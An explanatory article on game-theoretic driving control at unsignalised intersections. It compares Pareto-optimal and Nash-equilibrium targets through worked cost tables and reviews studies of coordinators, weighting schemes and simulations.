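# Pareto-Optimal and Nash-Equilibrium Driving Control at Intersections

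## What do vehicles dispute at an intersection without signals, and what are the two targets?

At an unsignalised intersection, which has no traffic lights, vehicles that arrive at about the same time work out among themselves who goes first, or follow priority rules such as a give-way sign on the minor road. Driving software for these intersections can aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which no vehicle can do better without another doing worse, or a Nash equilibrium, in which no vehicle gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers disagree about which to choose. For instance, Song and Lin (2023), in *Non-zero-sum Game Control for Multi-vehicle Driving via Reinforcement Learning*, set Pareto optimality aside as unrealistic for drivers who do not cooperate, and compute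 equilibrium strategies instead.

### The conflict

Vehicles dispute small patches of road where their paths cross, merge or part and they can collide. Traffic engineers call these patches conflict points. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, count 32 of them for motor vehicles at a standard four-leg intersection: 8 where paths merge, 8 where they part and 16 where they cross. Left turns account for 12 of the 16 crossing points, and the other 4 are where two straight paths cross.

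Only one vehicle can occupy a crossing point at a time. If two would reach it together, at least one has to slow down and lose time. Whether they conflict depends on the gap between their arrivals, which engineers estimate by dividing each vehicle's remaining distance by its speed and taking the difference. A car 30 metres away and another 35 metres away, both moving at 10 metres per second, would arrive half a second apart, which is close enough to collide or nearly collide. Cars arriving ten seconds apart would not conflict.

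Traffic lights prevent disputes over the crossing points by opening them to different streams at different times, though Qin and colleagues note that this also limits the intersection's capacity. Without lights, drivers have to settle who goes first, largely without words. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, mention creeping forward and hesitating among the cues that a driver, or a driving computer, has to read. Misreading these cues can cause fatal crashes. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2020) cites a US Federal Highway Administration report that almost 70% of deaths in intersection-related accidents occurred at unsignalised intersections. This share doesn't measure the risk per crossing, because it also depends on how many intersections have no lights.

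Priority rules partly settle in advance who goes first. In the simulations of *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), vehicles on a major road passed through at close to their target speeds. Minor-road vehicles already at the conflict area sped up to clear it, and the rest waited. With the same starting conditions but no distinction between major and minor road, vehicles settled the order by accelerating and braking alone. Leading vehicles went first, and the ones behind yielded as needed.

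### Players, strategies and costs

Describing the dispute as a game requires specifying the players, what each can do and what each outcome is worth to them. The players are the vehicles, meaning the driver or software controlling each one. A strategy is a complete rule for what a vehicle does in every situation it may meet. In the simplest models, a strategy is just "go" or "yield". In Song and Lin's work, it is a neural network that repeatedly computes an acceleration and a steering angle from the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, until the vehicle it controls has crossed the intersection.

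Each vehicle also has a cost, a single number that its driver or software tries to keep low. It can combine delay, risk, discomfort and deviation from the path. Many papers instead use payoffs or utilities, which the players try to make large; reversing the sign converts one into the other. Song and Lin add up the squares of the car's deviations from its planned path, correct heading and desired speed. Their cost also rises with hard acceleration and sharp steering, to account for comfort, and includes a safety term that grows when another vehicle comes too close.

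*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) uses a shorter formula, with one term for speed error, one for acceleration and one for closeness. The closeness term is tanh(β(d − x)) + 1, where x is the distance between the two vehicles, d is a chosen safety distance, and β sets how abruptly the penalty rises. The term is close to 0 when the vehicles are far apart, equals 1 at the safety distance, and rises towards 2 as they get closer. Weights on the three terms set the trade-off between them, so a higher weight on speed error makes a vehicle behave more like an impatient driver.

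The closeness term turns the problem into a game because, at a crossing, a car's cost of going depends on whether the other car goes too. A car alone on the road could minimise its cost by ordinary optimisation.

A game is non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements on a joint plan. Qin and colleagues note that this does not rule out cooperation, since players who choose independently may still make choices that suit everyone. A non-cooperative vehicle is one whose driver or software minimises its own cost and has no commitment to a joint plan. Lin and Tian draw the line slightly differently, describing cooperative driving as vehicles communicating or coordinating to optimise shared outcomes. But communication alone cannot be enough, because a car can announce by radio that it will yield and then go. The choice between the two targets depends on whether anything holds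 a vehicle to its announcement.

### The two targets, exactly

The vehicles are numbered from 1 to n, and s is a list of strategies, one for each vehicle. The cost to vehicle i when every vehicle follows its strategy in s is Jᵢ(s), and (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is the list s with only vehicle i's strategy replaced by another strategy tᵢ.

The list s is a **Nash equilibrium** if, for every vehicle i and every strategy tᵢ open to it,

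Jᵢ(s) ≤ Jᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The list s, or the outcome it produces, is **Pareto-optimal** if there is no other list t such that

Jᵢ(t) ≤ Jᵢ(s) for every vehicle i, and Jⱼ(t) < Jⱼ(s) for at least one vehicle j.

The **social cost** of s is the sum of all the vehicles' costs,

C(s) = J₁(s) + J₂(s) + … + Jₙ(s),

and the **social optimum** is the outcome with the lowest social cost.

The Nash condition covers changes by only one vehicle at a time, so two vehicles can be in equilibrium even if both would gain by changing their actions together. The Pareto condition covers joint changes, but an outcome can be Pareto-optimal even if one vehicle would gain by changing its action alone.

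A social optimum is always Pareto-optimal. Ajorlou's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to Network Models*, leave the reason as a question for students. If another outcome lowered one vehicle's cost without raising any other's, its total cost would be smaller, so the first outcome could not have been the social optimum. A Pareto-optimal outcome may still have a large total cost, so it need not be a social optimum.

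In some games, no outcome is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. The standard example, which Ajorlou also uses, is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose to betray the other or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets a penalty of 2; if both betray, each gets 4; if only one betrays, the betrayer gets 1 and the other 5. Betraying brings a lower penalty whatever the other does (1 instead of 2, or 4 instead of 5), so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

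### Two cars at a crossing

In the simplest model, two self-interested drivers at a crossing do not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cars A and B approach on crossing paths, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the first loses nothing and the second loses 4 seconds. If both yield, each loses 6 seconds, because they have both stopped and still have to work out who moves. If both go, they collide and each loses 100 seconds, a figure that stands for an outcome far worse than any wait.

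| A | B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Social cost | Nash equilibrium? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | yields | 0 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| yields | goes | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| yields | yields | 6 | 6 | 12 | no | no |
| goes | goes | 100 | 100 | 200 | no | no |

When A goes and B yields, neither car can lower its cost by switching alone. A's cost would rise from 0 to 6 if it yielded, and B's would rise from 4 to 100 if it went. This outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and by symmetry so is the one in which B goes and A yields. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either car could cut its cost from 6 to 0 by going. A collision, in which both go, is not one either, because either car could cut its cost from 100 to 4 by yielding.

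Both orders of passage are Pareto-optimal as well. When A goes first, its cost is 0, and its cost in every other outcome is at least 4, so no change can help B without hurting A. The same reasoning applies when B goes first. Mutual yielding is not Pareto-optimal, since either order of passage gives both cars a lower cost.

This is the game of chicken, which Lin and Tian describe as a seminal model of two vehicles at an unsignalised crossing. Kesselheim and Heuser (2023), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, set nearly the same game as a university exercise, with penalties of 100 for a crash, 1 for stopping and 0 for crossing alone. Several equilibria can also arise when the vehicles have more than two options. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) analyses a game in which each of two vehicles chooses a time instead of a yes or no, and proves that at least one equilibrium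 without random choice always exists. In some cases there are several, and different vehicles prefer different ones.

The game has another equilibrium if the cars can choose at random. Game theorists call a strategy mixed when it picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and pure when it does not. Suppose B goes with probability p. A's average loss, in seconds, is then 100p if it goes and 4p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2p, if it yields. These are equal when p is 1/17. If each car goes with that probability, neither can reduce its average loss by changing its strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Each car loses about 5.9 seconds on average, and they collide about once in 289 encounters. Both cars would lose less time under either fixed order of passage, so this Nash equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal. Only the pure-strategy equilibria in this game have both properties.

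All of this depends on the numbers in the table. Real controllers use other numbers, and a poor cost function can make a bad outcome an equilibrium. Kataria and colleagues ran a controller that selects a Nash equilibrium, first in simulation and then on one-tenth-scale cars. When the two cars started from rest in equal positions, both yielded and neither moved. This standstill is not an equilibrium in the table. But the cost function Kataria and colleagues used covers only the next 1.5 seconds, so an endless wait counts as a short one. That is probably part of the reason standing still could be each car's best reply to the other.

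### When waiting costs one car more

In the equal game, both orders of passage have a social cost of 4, so there is no need to choose between Pareto optimality and the social optimum. The two targets differ if B is a loaded lorry, which takes a long time to regain its speed after a stop. B then loses 10 seconds instead of 4 when it yields to A, and 12 instead of 6 when both yield, while A's delays stay the same.

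| A | B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Social cost | Nash equilibrium? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | yields | 0 | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| yields | goes | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| yields | yields | 6 | 12 | 18 | no | no |
| goes | goes | 100 | 100 | 200 | no | no |

The same checks give the same answers. If A goes first, B would rather lose 10 seconds than collide, and A has no reason to stop. If B goes first, A would rather lose 4 seconds than collide. Both orders remain equilibria and both remain Pareto-optimal, because moving from one to the other always costs somebody something. But their social costs are now 10 and 4. Only the order in which the lorry goes first is the social optimum, and neither the Nash condition nor the Pareto condition singles it out. (The ratio of the worst equilibrium's social cost to the optimum's has a name, the price of anarchy.)

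So "Pareto-optimal" does not mean "globally best". In the table, A going first is Pareto-optimal but wastes six seconds. Some of the literature on driving control still uses the term that way. Song and Lin, for example, call Pareto optimality "a global optimal state" when they describe two earlier controllers that aimed at it. Similarly, *Cooperative Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections* (2022) defines a Nash equilibrium as the optimal combination of strategies "from a global perspective", but the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample.

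The word "global" is better justified in *Optimal Cooperative Driving at Signal-Free Intersections with Polynomial-Time Complexity* (2021). Its globally optimal solution is the one with the lowest total passing time, a single figure for the whole group and thus the same kind of target as the social optimum. The researchers checked their method against a search through all the possibilities, with 5 to 24 vehicles, and the total passing times were equal. *Pareto-optimal lane-changing motion planning in mixed traffic* (2021) uses "Pareto-optimal" carefully, to describe a whole set of solutions. When there are several objectives, there is generally no single best solution, only a range of trade-offs from which someone still has to choose.

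Readers can't tell from the label "Pareto-optimal" how much total delay a controller causes. They need the social cost for that, but its weakness is that it requires a common unit. If an engineer counted each second of the lorry's time as a fifth of a second of A's, B's cost for yielding would fall from 10 to 2. The total cost would then be 2 if A went first and 4 if B did, so the social optimum would switch to A going first. The equilibria and the Pareto-optimal outcomes would not change, because both conditions compare each vehicle's costs only with that vehicle's own. An engineer who aims only at Pareto optimality can therefore avoid deciding how to weight each vehicle's time, which the social optimum requires, but won't know which vehicle should go first.

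Qin and colleagues see another problem with group totals. They observe that most traffic-management strategies treat vehicles as altruists, with some waiting for the benefit of all and getting no compensation. In the unequal game, A is the uncompensated vehicle, giving up 4 seconds so that the lorry can save 10.

### A target for control and a prediction about drivers

The same equations can set a target for control software or predict what drivers will do. Engineers judge a target by the safety and delay that result, and they test a prediction by observing drivers. The objection that Pareto-optimal control is unrealistic because drivers pursue their own ends uses a prediction about drivers to argue against a target for software.

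Song and Lin use the Nash equilibrium as a target, so their software learns equilibrium strategies and then drives by them. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict how vehicles behave, because they needed simulated traffic for testing autonomous driving systems. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, they built a game model that pairs vehicles as leader and follower, and checked whether it could reproduce scenarios from recorded traffic. A model whose vehicles crossed more efficiently than real ones would have been worse for this purpose.

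A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player has a reason to change, but its use as a prediction is limited because it doesn't explain how players would get there. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no rule for adjusting behaviour over time that meets a few minimal requirements leads to Nash equilibria in every game. They conclude that the concept is a fundamentally incomplete description of how agents behave in the long run. The theorem is about games in general, so it does not show that drivers fail to reach an equilibrium in a game as small as the two-car crossing, but it does mean that we cannot assume they will.

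A single car's controller cannot keep the two purposes entirely apart, because an equilibrium consists of strategies for all the vehicles and the controller governs only one. In the procedure of Kataria and colleagues, for example, the computer goes through every pair of accelerations at each step, one for its own car and one for the other. It predicts both paths over the next 1.5 seconds and picks the pair that scores best. It then applies the acceleration chosen for its own car, while the one chosen for the other car is a forecast that the other car need not follow.

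Kataria and colleagues tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. In some runs, the other car held a constant speed regardless of other traffic, and the car under Nash control yielded. It could yield because it recomputes its decision from sensor readings many times a second, which lets it correct a bad forecast quickly. In other runs, the other car approached fast and then braked. In the tests with physical cars, the car under Nash control had already stopped by then, and it stayed stopped after the other car had slowed down.

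## What does a Pareto-optimal controller do, and what does it need from each vehicle?

A controller that aims for a Pareto-optimal outcome has to plan for all the vehicles together. In many designs, a central coordinator (a computer at the intersection) collects the vehicles' data and assigns passing times or speeds. In others, the vehicles exchange data and solve the joint problem themselves. Either way, each vehicle reports where it is, how fast it is moving and where it is going. The controller combines the vehicles' costs into a joint cost, usually a weighted sum, and searches for the speeds or order of passage that minimize it. The vehicles carry out the plan, and the cycle repeats until they have crossed.

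### One controller, step by step

*Agent-Based Game Theory Modeling for Driverless Vehicles at Intersections* (Rakha, Zohdy and Kamalanathsharma, 2013) describes an early example, a coordinator that takes charge of vehicles 200 metres before the intersection. Every half second, each vehicle sends its location, speed, acceleration and physical characteristics, such as weight and engine power. The coordinator also has data on the speed limit, the number of lanes and whether the road is wet.

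It first predicts what would happen if every vehicle accelerated to the maximum speed. For each place where two paths cross, it calculates how long both vehicles would be there at once. If there is no overlap anywhere, they can all go ahead. Otherwise, the coordinator picks one vehicle to adjust. It predicts what would happen if that vehicle accelerated, kept its speed or slowed down while the others carried on as before. With four vehicles, this gives 12 options. The score of each option is

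U = total overlap time + total delay,

and the coordinator chooses the option with the lowest score. A vehicle too close to stop before the intersection gets an infinite score, which rules it out.

The formula counts a second of overlap the same as a second of delay. A plan with half a second of overlap, meaning a predicted collision, would therefore score better than a safe plan with one more second of delay. Safety depends on the coordinator removing the overlap in later steps.

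Rakha and colleagues simulated four automated cars, one on each approach, 1,000 times with random entry times, speeds and accelerations. The cars' total delay averaged about 19 seconds, compared with 54 seconds at a four-way stop. The report describes this 35-second saving as approximately 70%, though it is closer to 65%. A four-way stop is also a weak baseline, because every car has to stop even when nothing is coming. In preliminary simulations, a related controller in the same report reduced delay by about 91% and fuel use by about 82% compared with traffic lights.

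Rakha and colleagues call the coordinator's choice a Nash equilibrium, and Qin and colleagues list a conference version of the controller among Nash equilibrium models. The label is correct but adds little here, because all the players share the score U. When U is at its lowest, no player can reduce it by changing their own action. The Pareto-optimal and Nash-equilibrium targets can differ only when each vehicle has its own cost.

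### How the weights choose the outcome

When vehicles have their own costs, a controller can minimise

w₁J₁(s) + w₂J₂(s) + … + wₙJₙ(s),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive numbers. With every weight equal to 1, the sum is the social cost. Any outcome that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, for the same reason that the social optimum is.

Suppose two identical cars would reach a crossing point at the same moment but need to be 2 seconds apart. Car A speeds up to arrive a seconds early, and car B slows down to arrive b seconds late, so a + b = 2. Each car's penalty is the square of its change in arrival time, because large changes are disproportionately unpleasant. If A's penalty has weight w and B's has weight 1 − w, the controller minimises wa² + (1 − w)b², which gives a = 2(1 − w) and b = 2w.

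| Weight on A's cost | A arrives early by | B arrives late by | Cost to A | Cost to B | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 s | 1 s | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

All three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and so are the ones in between. Raising the weight on A's cost makes A's adjustment smaller and B's larger. The Pareto condition doesn't determine the weight, so a carmaker, a road authority or someone else has to choose it, even if they choose equal weights. Qin and colleagues note that a traveller catching a flight generally values time more than someone going shopping.

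When the controller chooses only the order in which vehicles pass, a small change in the weights can change which vehicle goes first. In the earlier example, where waiting delays the lorry by 10 seconds and the car by 4, the controller sends the lorry first unless the weight on the car's delay is more than 2.5 times the weight on the lorry's.

Minimising a weighted sum can also rule out some Pareto-optimal outcomes, whatever the weights. Suppose the car and the lorry could both slow down a little, so that the car lost 3 seconds and the lorry 4. This compromise is Pareto-optimal, since letting either vehicle go first would make the other worse off. But it has a lower weighted sum than "car first" only if the car's weight is less than twice the lorry's, and a lower one than "lorry first" only if the car's weight is more than four times the lorry's. No weights meet both conditions, so a controller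 that minimises a weighted sum would never choose the compromise, even if both drivers thought it the fairest outcome.

### Letting driving style set the weights

One way to choose the weights is to derive them from each vehicle's driving style. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, gave each vehicle an aggressiveness setting from −1, very cautious, to 1, very aggressive. This setting determines how the vehicle's own cost is divided between safety and speed. They count equally at 0, and speed gets about 83% of the weight at 0.8. The setting also determines the balance between taking part in a group plan and minimizing the vehicle's own cost.

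Participation is highest at a setting of 0 and falls along a bell curve on both sides. At 0.8 or −0.8, it is about 13% of its peak. Participation is also the weight on a vehicle's cost in the group total, so a very cautious vehicle counts for as little in that total as a very aggressive one. Hang and colleagues assume this curve, and it is hard to see why cautious drivers should have so little influence.

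If no vehicle takes part in the group plan, each minimises its own cost. If all take part fully, the controller minimises the sum of their costs. Hang and colleagues compared these two extremes with their mixed scheme in a simulation of four connected vehicles. V1, with an aggressiveness of 0.8, had to cross paths or merge with the other three, whose aggressiveness was close to 0. The table gives root-mean-square speeds in metres per second, a type of average that gives higher speeds extra weight.

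| Vehicle | Each minimises its own cost | Mixed scheme | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 6.29 | 6.14 | 6.07 |
| V2 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| V3 | 4.01 | 4.29 | 4.85 |
| V4 | 5.31 | 5.35 | 5.74 |
| All four | 4.83 | 4.96 | 5.23 |

Minimising the summed cost raised the overall speed by 8% compared with the self-interested version. V2 gained the most speed, at 30%. V1 slowed by about 3%, but its shortest time to collision with another vehicle rose from 1.52 to 2.01 seconds. Because V1's cost includes safety as well as speed, the speeds alone don't show whether it lost overall. The speeds also come from a single starting arrangement.

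Cooperation can speed up every vehicle. In an eight-vehicle test, Hang and colleagues compared the mixed scheme with an earlier method in which vehicles resolve conflicts without a central manager. All eight went faster under the mixed scheme, and the overall speed rose from 4.60 to 5.77 metres per second, but some pairs passed closer together.

### Two "Pareto" controllers that may choose among equilibria

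When Song and Lin reject Pareto optimality as unrealistic, they cite two controllers, one by Yang and colleagues (2016) and one by Cheng and colleagues (2018). Both model the approach to an intersection as a repeated game, in which two vehicles repeatedly choose actions as they get closer.

Qin and colleagues' review partly describes the 2016 and 2018 models. The 2016 model measures safety by the difference between the vehicles' arrival times at the conflict point, allowing for their acceleration, and efficiency by how much a vehicle's speed changes from one step to the next. The 2018 model, which guides vehicles' speeds to avoid collisions, estimates arrival times more simply, by dividing distance by current speed.

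The 2016 model may choose among Nash equilibria rather than replace them. Its designers analysed the problem of several Nash equilibria in their game, then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far, to find an optimal solution. This order suggests that the algorithm searches over the equilibria, in which case the controller picks the best one. Qin and colleagues put both models in a group labelled "Nash equilibrium/Pareto efficiency", which fits this reading, though the label could also cover models that use only one of the two.

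If that reading is right, Song and Lin's objection is weaker against the 2016 model than it looks. A self-interested vehicle has no reason to leave an equilibrium on its own, even if a designer chose that equilibrium for its efficiency. The vehicles would still all need to expect the same equilibrium, but they would not have to act against their own interests.

### Dividing the gains

A group plan can also compensate the vehicles that wait. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative driving model for non-signalized intersections with cooperative games*, divide the gains from cooperation by the Shapley value, a rule based on how much each player adds to a group. Vehicle i's share is

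φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of vehicles in S, and v(S) is the gain that S can achieve by itself. In other words, the vehicles join the group one at a time, and each one's share is what it adds on joining, averaged over all possible joining orders.

In the example of the car and the lorry, suppose the car would go first without an agreement. The social cost would then be 10 seconds. Letting the lorry go first reduces it to 4, a gain of 6 seconds that neither vehicle can achieve alone. The Shapley value gives each of them 3. But the car loses 4 seconds by waiting, so the lorry must give it something worth 7 seconds. Both then end up 3 seconds ahead, since the lorry saves 10 and gives away 7.

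Vehicles can't transfer time to each other, so putting the division into practice would require money, future priority or some other form of compensation. Without it, the Shapley value shows what would be fair, but the car is still 4 seconds worse off. The rule also takes a lot of computation, because the controller needs a value for every possible group of vehicles, and the number of groups doubles with each extra vehicle. Ten vehicles can form 1,023 groups.

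Yang and colleagues build the gains from measures of safety, speed and comfort, and allow for differences between drivers. They report that the model worked in simulations with several starting conditions.

### Finding the order of passage

The hardest part of the joint problem is often choosing the order in which vehicles cross. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) notes that a computer that controls all the vehicles can find the most efficient order by checking every possibility. But five vehicles can cross one at a time in 120 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Many controllers therefore avoid checking them all. According to *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025), some fix the order by a rule such as first come, first served, and optimise only the speeds. A few optimise both together.

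*Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes how a coordinator can schedule a single vehicle. The coordinator calculates the earliest and latest times the vehicle could leave the intersection on an energy-optimal path, then looks for the earliest time in that range that meets the safety constraints. If there is none, no energy-optimal path of this kind is safe.

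First come, first served is simple, but it ignores how much each vehicle loses by waiting. A car that arrives just before the lorry would go first, which raises the social cost from 4 seconds to 10. *Cooperative Game Approach to Merging Sequence and Optimal Trajectory Planning* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2022) instead adjusts the order as vehicles approach, to minimise a joint cost of travel time, fuel and passenger comfort. It splits the problem into two-vehicle games to save computing time. The method used less fuel than serving vehicles in order of arrival.

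*Game-theory-inspired hierarchical distributed control strategy for cooperative intersection considering priority negotiation* divides control into three layers. The top layer looks for the most efficient crossing order using the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the middle layer, the vehicles bargain over their actions given that order. The bottom layer plans movements that are comfortable and physically feasible. The researchers tested the scheme with real control hardware connected to a simulation. They compared it with other controllers, including one based on a Nash game, while holding the order fixed. They also compared negotiated priority with fixed priority. They report that the scheme improved traffic efficiency while keeping the vehicles safe.

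### From simulation to small cars

Controllers of this kind have now been tested outside simulation, but mostly at a small scale. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025), a roadside system set the priorities and speeds of five connected miniature cars, which crossed without colliding at up to half a metre per second. The researchers then replaced one of the five with a human-driven car, and the system resumed its usual management of the other four after that car had crossed. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) reports that connected miniature cars crossed an intersection without signals and without stopping.

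*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) tested a central controller on 2,000 simulated passages by connected vehicles. The controller did better on efficiency, safety and comfort than either a system in which each vehicle decided for itself or a simple rule-based controller. The sites included a junction with traffic lights and a motorway-style merge, so the result is not limited to unsignalised intersections. Replacing traffic lights with communication between vehicles remains a proposal for ordinary roads, and *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) still calls it "disruptive".

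### What the vehicles have to supply

All these controllers need reliable communication. The 2,000-passage simulation included a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds for sending data and making decisions. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels half a metre in that time, which a controller can allow for. Lost messages are harder to handle. Qin and colleagues warn that fast-moving vehicles can drop out of the network, and that dense traffic can overload it with messages.

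Enough of the traffic must also be equipped to take part. Rakha and colleagues and Hang and colleagues both assume that every vehicle is equipped. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* relaxes this requirement with an algorithm that improves the order only for pairs of conflicting connected vehicles, to reduce the expected overall delay. Pedestrians and cyclists are a separate difficulty because a coordinator can't assign them a speed. Qin and colleagues count 24 points at a standard four-leg intersection where pedestrian and cyclist paths conflict with those of motor vehicles.

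The vehicles must also use the same weights. Suppose the car's software gives the car three times the lorry's weight, while the lorry's software weights them equally. The car's software will plan for the car to go first, and the lorry's software will plan for the lorry to go first. Both plans are Pareto-optimal, but if each vehicle follows its own, they will collide. A central coordinator avoids this by making a single plan, though someone still has to choose its weights.

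The controller also depends on truthful reports. In another of Hang and colleagues' simulations, a car turning left averaged 4.96 metres per second when its aggressiveness was set to −0.8 and 6.26 metres per second when it was set to 1. The other two cars' settings were the same in both runs. A cautious car could therefore cross faster by reporting a higher aggressiveness. Its ride would be rougher and it would pass closer to one of the other cars, which might deter a nervous passenger but not one in a hurry.

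Finally, the vehicles must comply. Rakha and colleagues assume that every vehicle follows the coordinator's instructions, and say they model collaboration "to overcome any selfish behavior by any vehicle". This assumption excludes selfish drivers from the model but gives real drivers no reason to obey. A system could enforce compliance by taking over the vehicles' controls, as Hang and colleagues say centralised schemes do. Owners would then have to accept a car that sometimes waits when they would rather go. *Conflict Resolution Model of Automated Vehicles Based on Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Optimization* (2022) proposes a more flexible system that can choose between planning jointly and making non-cooperative decisions.

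## Why would self-interested drivers not carry out the efficient plan?

A plan that is good for the group can still give an individual driver a reason to break it. This is why Song and Lin aim for a Nash equilibrium. They write that vehicles "tend to be non-cooperative in the real world", and conclude that the "global optimal state" is out of reach. They make this case in a single sentence of their introduction and cite no evidence for it. Spelled out, the argument is:

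1. Each driver tries to keep their own cost low.
2. The efficient outcome requires at least one driver to accept a cost.
3. Nothing compels that driver to accept it.
4. The driver therefore deviates, and the efficient outcome breaks down.

A self-interested driver whom the plan puts at a disadvantage will deviate only if deviating leaves them better off. The last step of the argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that some driver could do better by changing their own action while everyone else keeps to the plan. This means that the efficient outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, which is true in only some traffic situations.

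Song and Lin's experiments don't show whether vehicles would depart from a Pareto-optimal plan, because none of them included a Pareto-optimal controller. In one test, two cars both tried to cross first, and the one due to arrive slightly later braked and steered aside. In another, four vehicles all used the same neural network, with the same weights on speed, safety and comfort, but whoever installs one network in four cars could also install a joint plan.

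### Blocking a junction

The argument holds when traffic is so heavy that the streets beyond a junction are full. Suppose drivers A and B are first in line on two crossing streets. Each can wait until there is room on the far side, or enter the junction and stop in the middle, blocking the other street. The table gives illustrative delays in minutes.

| A | B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Social cost | Nash equilibrium? | Pareto-optimal? |
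|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 10 | 10 | 20 | no | yes |
| enters | holds back | 8 | 15 | 23 | no | yes |
| holds back | enters | 15 | 8 | 23 | no | yes |
| enters | enters | 13 | 13 | 26 | yes | no |

Whatever the other driver does, entering saves a driver 2 minutes and delays the other by 5. Both therefore enter and lose 13 minutes each, although they would have lost only 10 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help by itself, since each driver would still save 2 minutes by breaking it.

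In *Influence of driver behavior in the emergence of traffic gridlocks*, Pazos (2020) simulated the effect of such behaviour on a city of 10 by 10 blocks with one-way, single-lane streets. The junctions had traffic lights, but a car stuck in the middle of a junction blocks the cross street with or without lights. Careful drivers entered a junction only if they had room to leave it, while aggressive drivers followed the car ahead regardless.

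When all the drivers were careful, traffic kept moving until cars almost filled the streets, but gridlock appeared when as few as 1% to 3% were aggressive. An agreement to hold back would therefore work only if almost everyone kept it. However, Pazos simulated three hours of unrelenting congestion, and notes that in a shorter rush hour it would take a larger share of aggressive drivers to cause gridlock. In light traffic, blocking did little or no harm. Pazos also fixed each driver's type in advance, so the simulation doesn't show whether blocking saves the blockers time.

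### Crossing an open junction

The argument fails in the two-car crossing game, where both Pareto-optimal outcomes are equilibria. The car that yields accepts the delay voluntarily because its only alternative is a collision.

The drivers can still disagree about who should yield. When B is the loaded lorry, the plan with the lowest social cost sends it first, but the car's driver would prefer to go first. The car's driver can't impose that order alone, because the lorry would also have to stop. If both drivers expect the car to go first, they may settle on this less efficient order. Song and Lin could then be right that the vehicles miss the social optimum, but the reason would be that the drivers failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium. Targeting Nash equilibrium instead of Pareto optimality would not solve this, because each order is both Pareto-optimal and a Nash equilibrium.

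The argument regains some strength when safety is a matter of degree. In the earlier example, two cars would reach a crossing point at the same moment and need to be 2 seconds apart, and each car's penalty is the square of its change in arrival time. If any shorter gap means a crash, every way of dividing the 2 seconds between them is an equilibrium, because neither car can safely shift its arrival time by less than its share.

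Suppose instead that a shorter gap is merely uncomfortable, and each car's cost also includes the square of the shortfall. The social cost is lowest when each car changes its arrival time by 0.8 seconds, for a gap of 1.6 seconds and a cost of 0.80 each. But if one car changed its time by only 0.6 seconds, its own cost would fall to 0.72 and the other's would rise to 1.00. At the equilibrium, each car changes its arrival time by about 0.67 seconds, for a gap of 1.33 seconds. Each car's cost is then 0.89, so both are worse off than under the efficient plan.

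Song and Lin's safety term is gradual in this way. It rises from zero once vehicles are within 5 metres of each other, and each vehicle counts only its own penalty. Their argument may therefore apply to their own model, even though it fails in the simple crossing game.

### Simulated drivers who ignore priority

Researchers have also simulated drivers who ignore priority rules, mostly with cellular automata, which divide the road into cells and move each car a whole number of cells per time step. In these studies, "cooperators" are drivers who follow the rule or give way, and "defectors" are those who push in.

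In *Dilemma game in a traffic model with the crossing*, Zhang and Zhang (2010) modelled two one-way circular streets that cross once. Each street has 500 cells, and cars can move up to five cells per step. When two cars approach the crossing together, one always goes and the other yields. The researchers varied how often the driver on the first street goes and measured total traffic flow, which is car density multiplied by average speed.

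Below 0.0625 cars per cell (one car every 16 cells), the two streams did not interfere with each other. Between that density and 0.167 (one car every six cells), total flow was highest when drivers on one street always yielded. Those drivers would move faster if they pushed in, and Zhang and Zhang expect them to do so until each street goes first half the time. This even split gave the lowest total flow in that range. Above 0.67 cars per cell, when traffic was jammed, it gave the highest, so self-interest no longer conflicted with efficiency.

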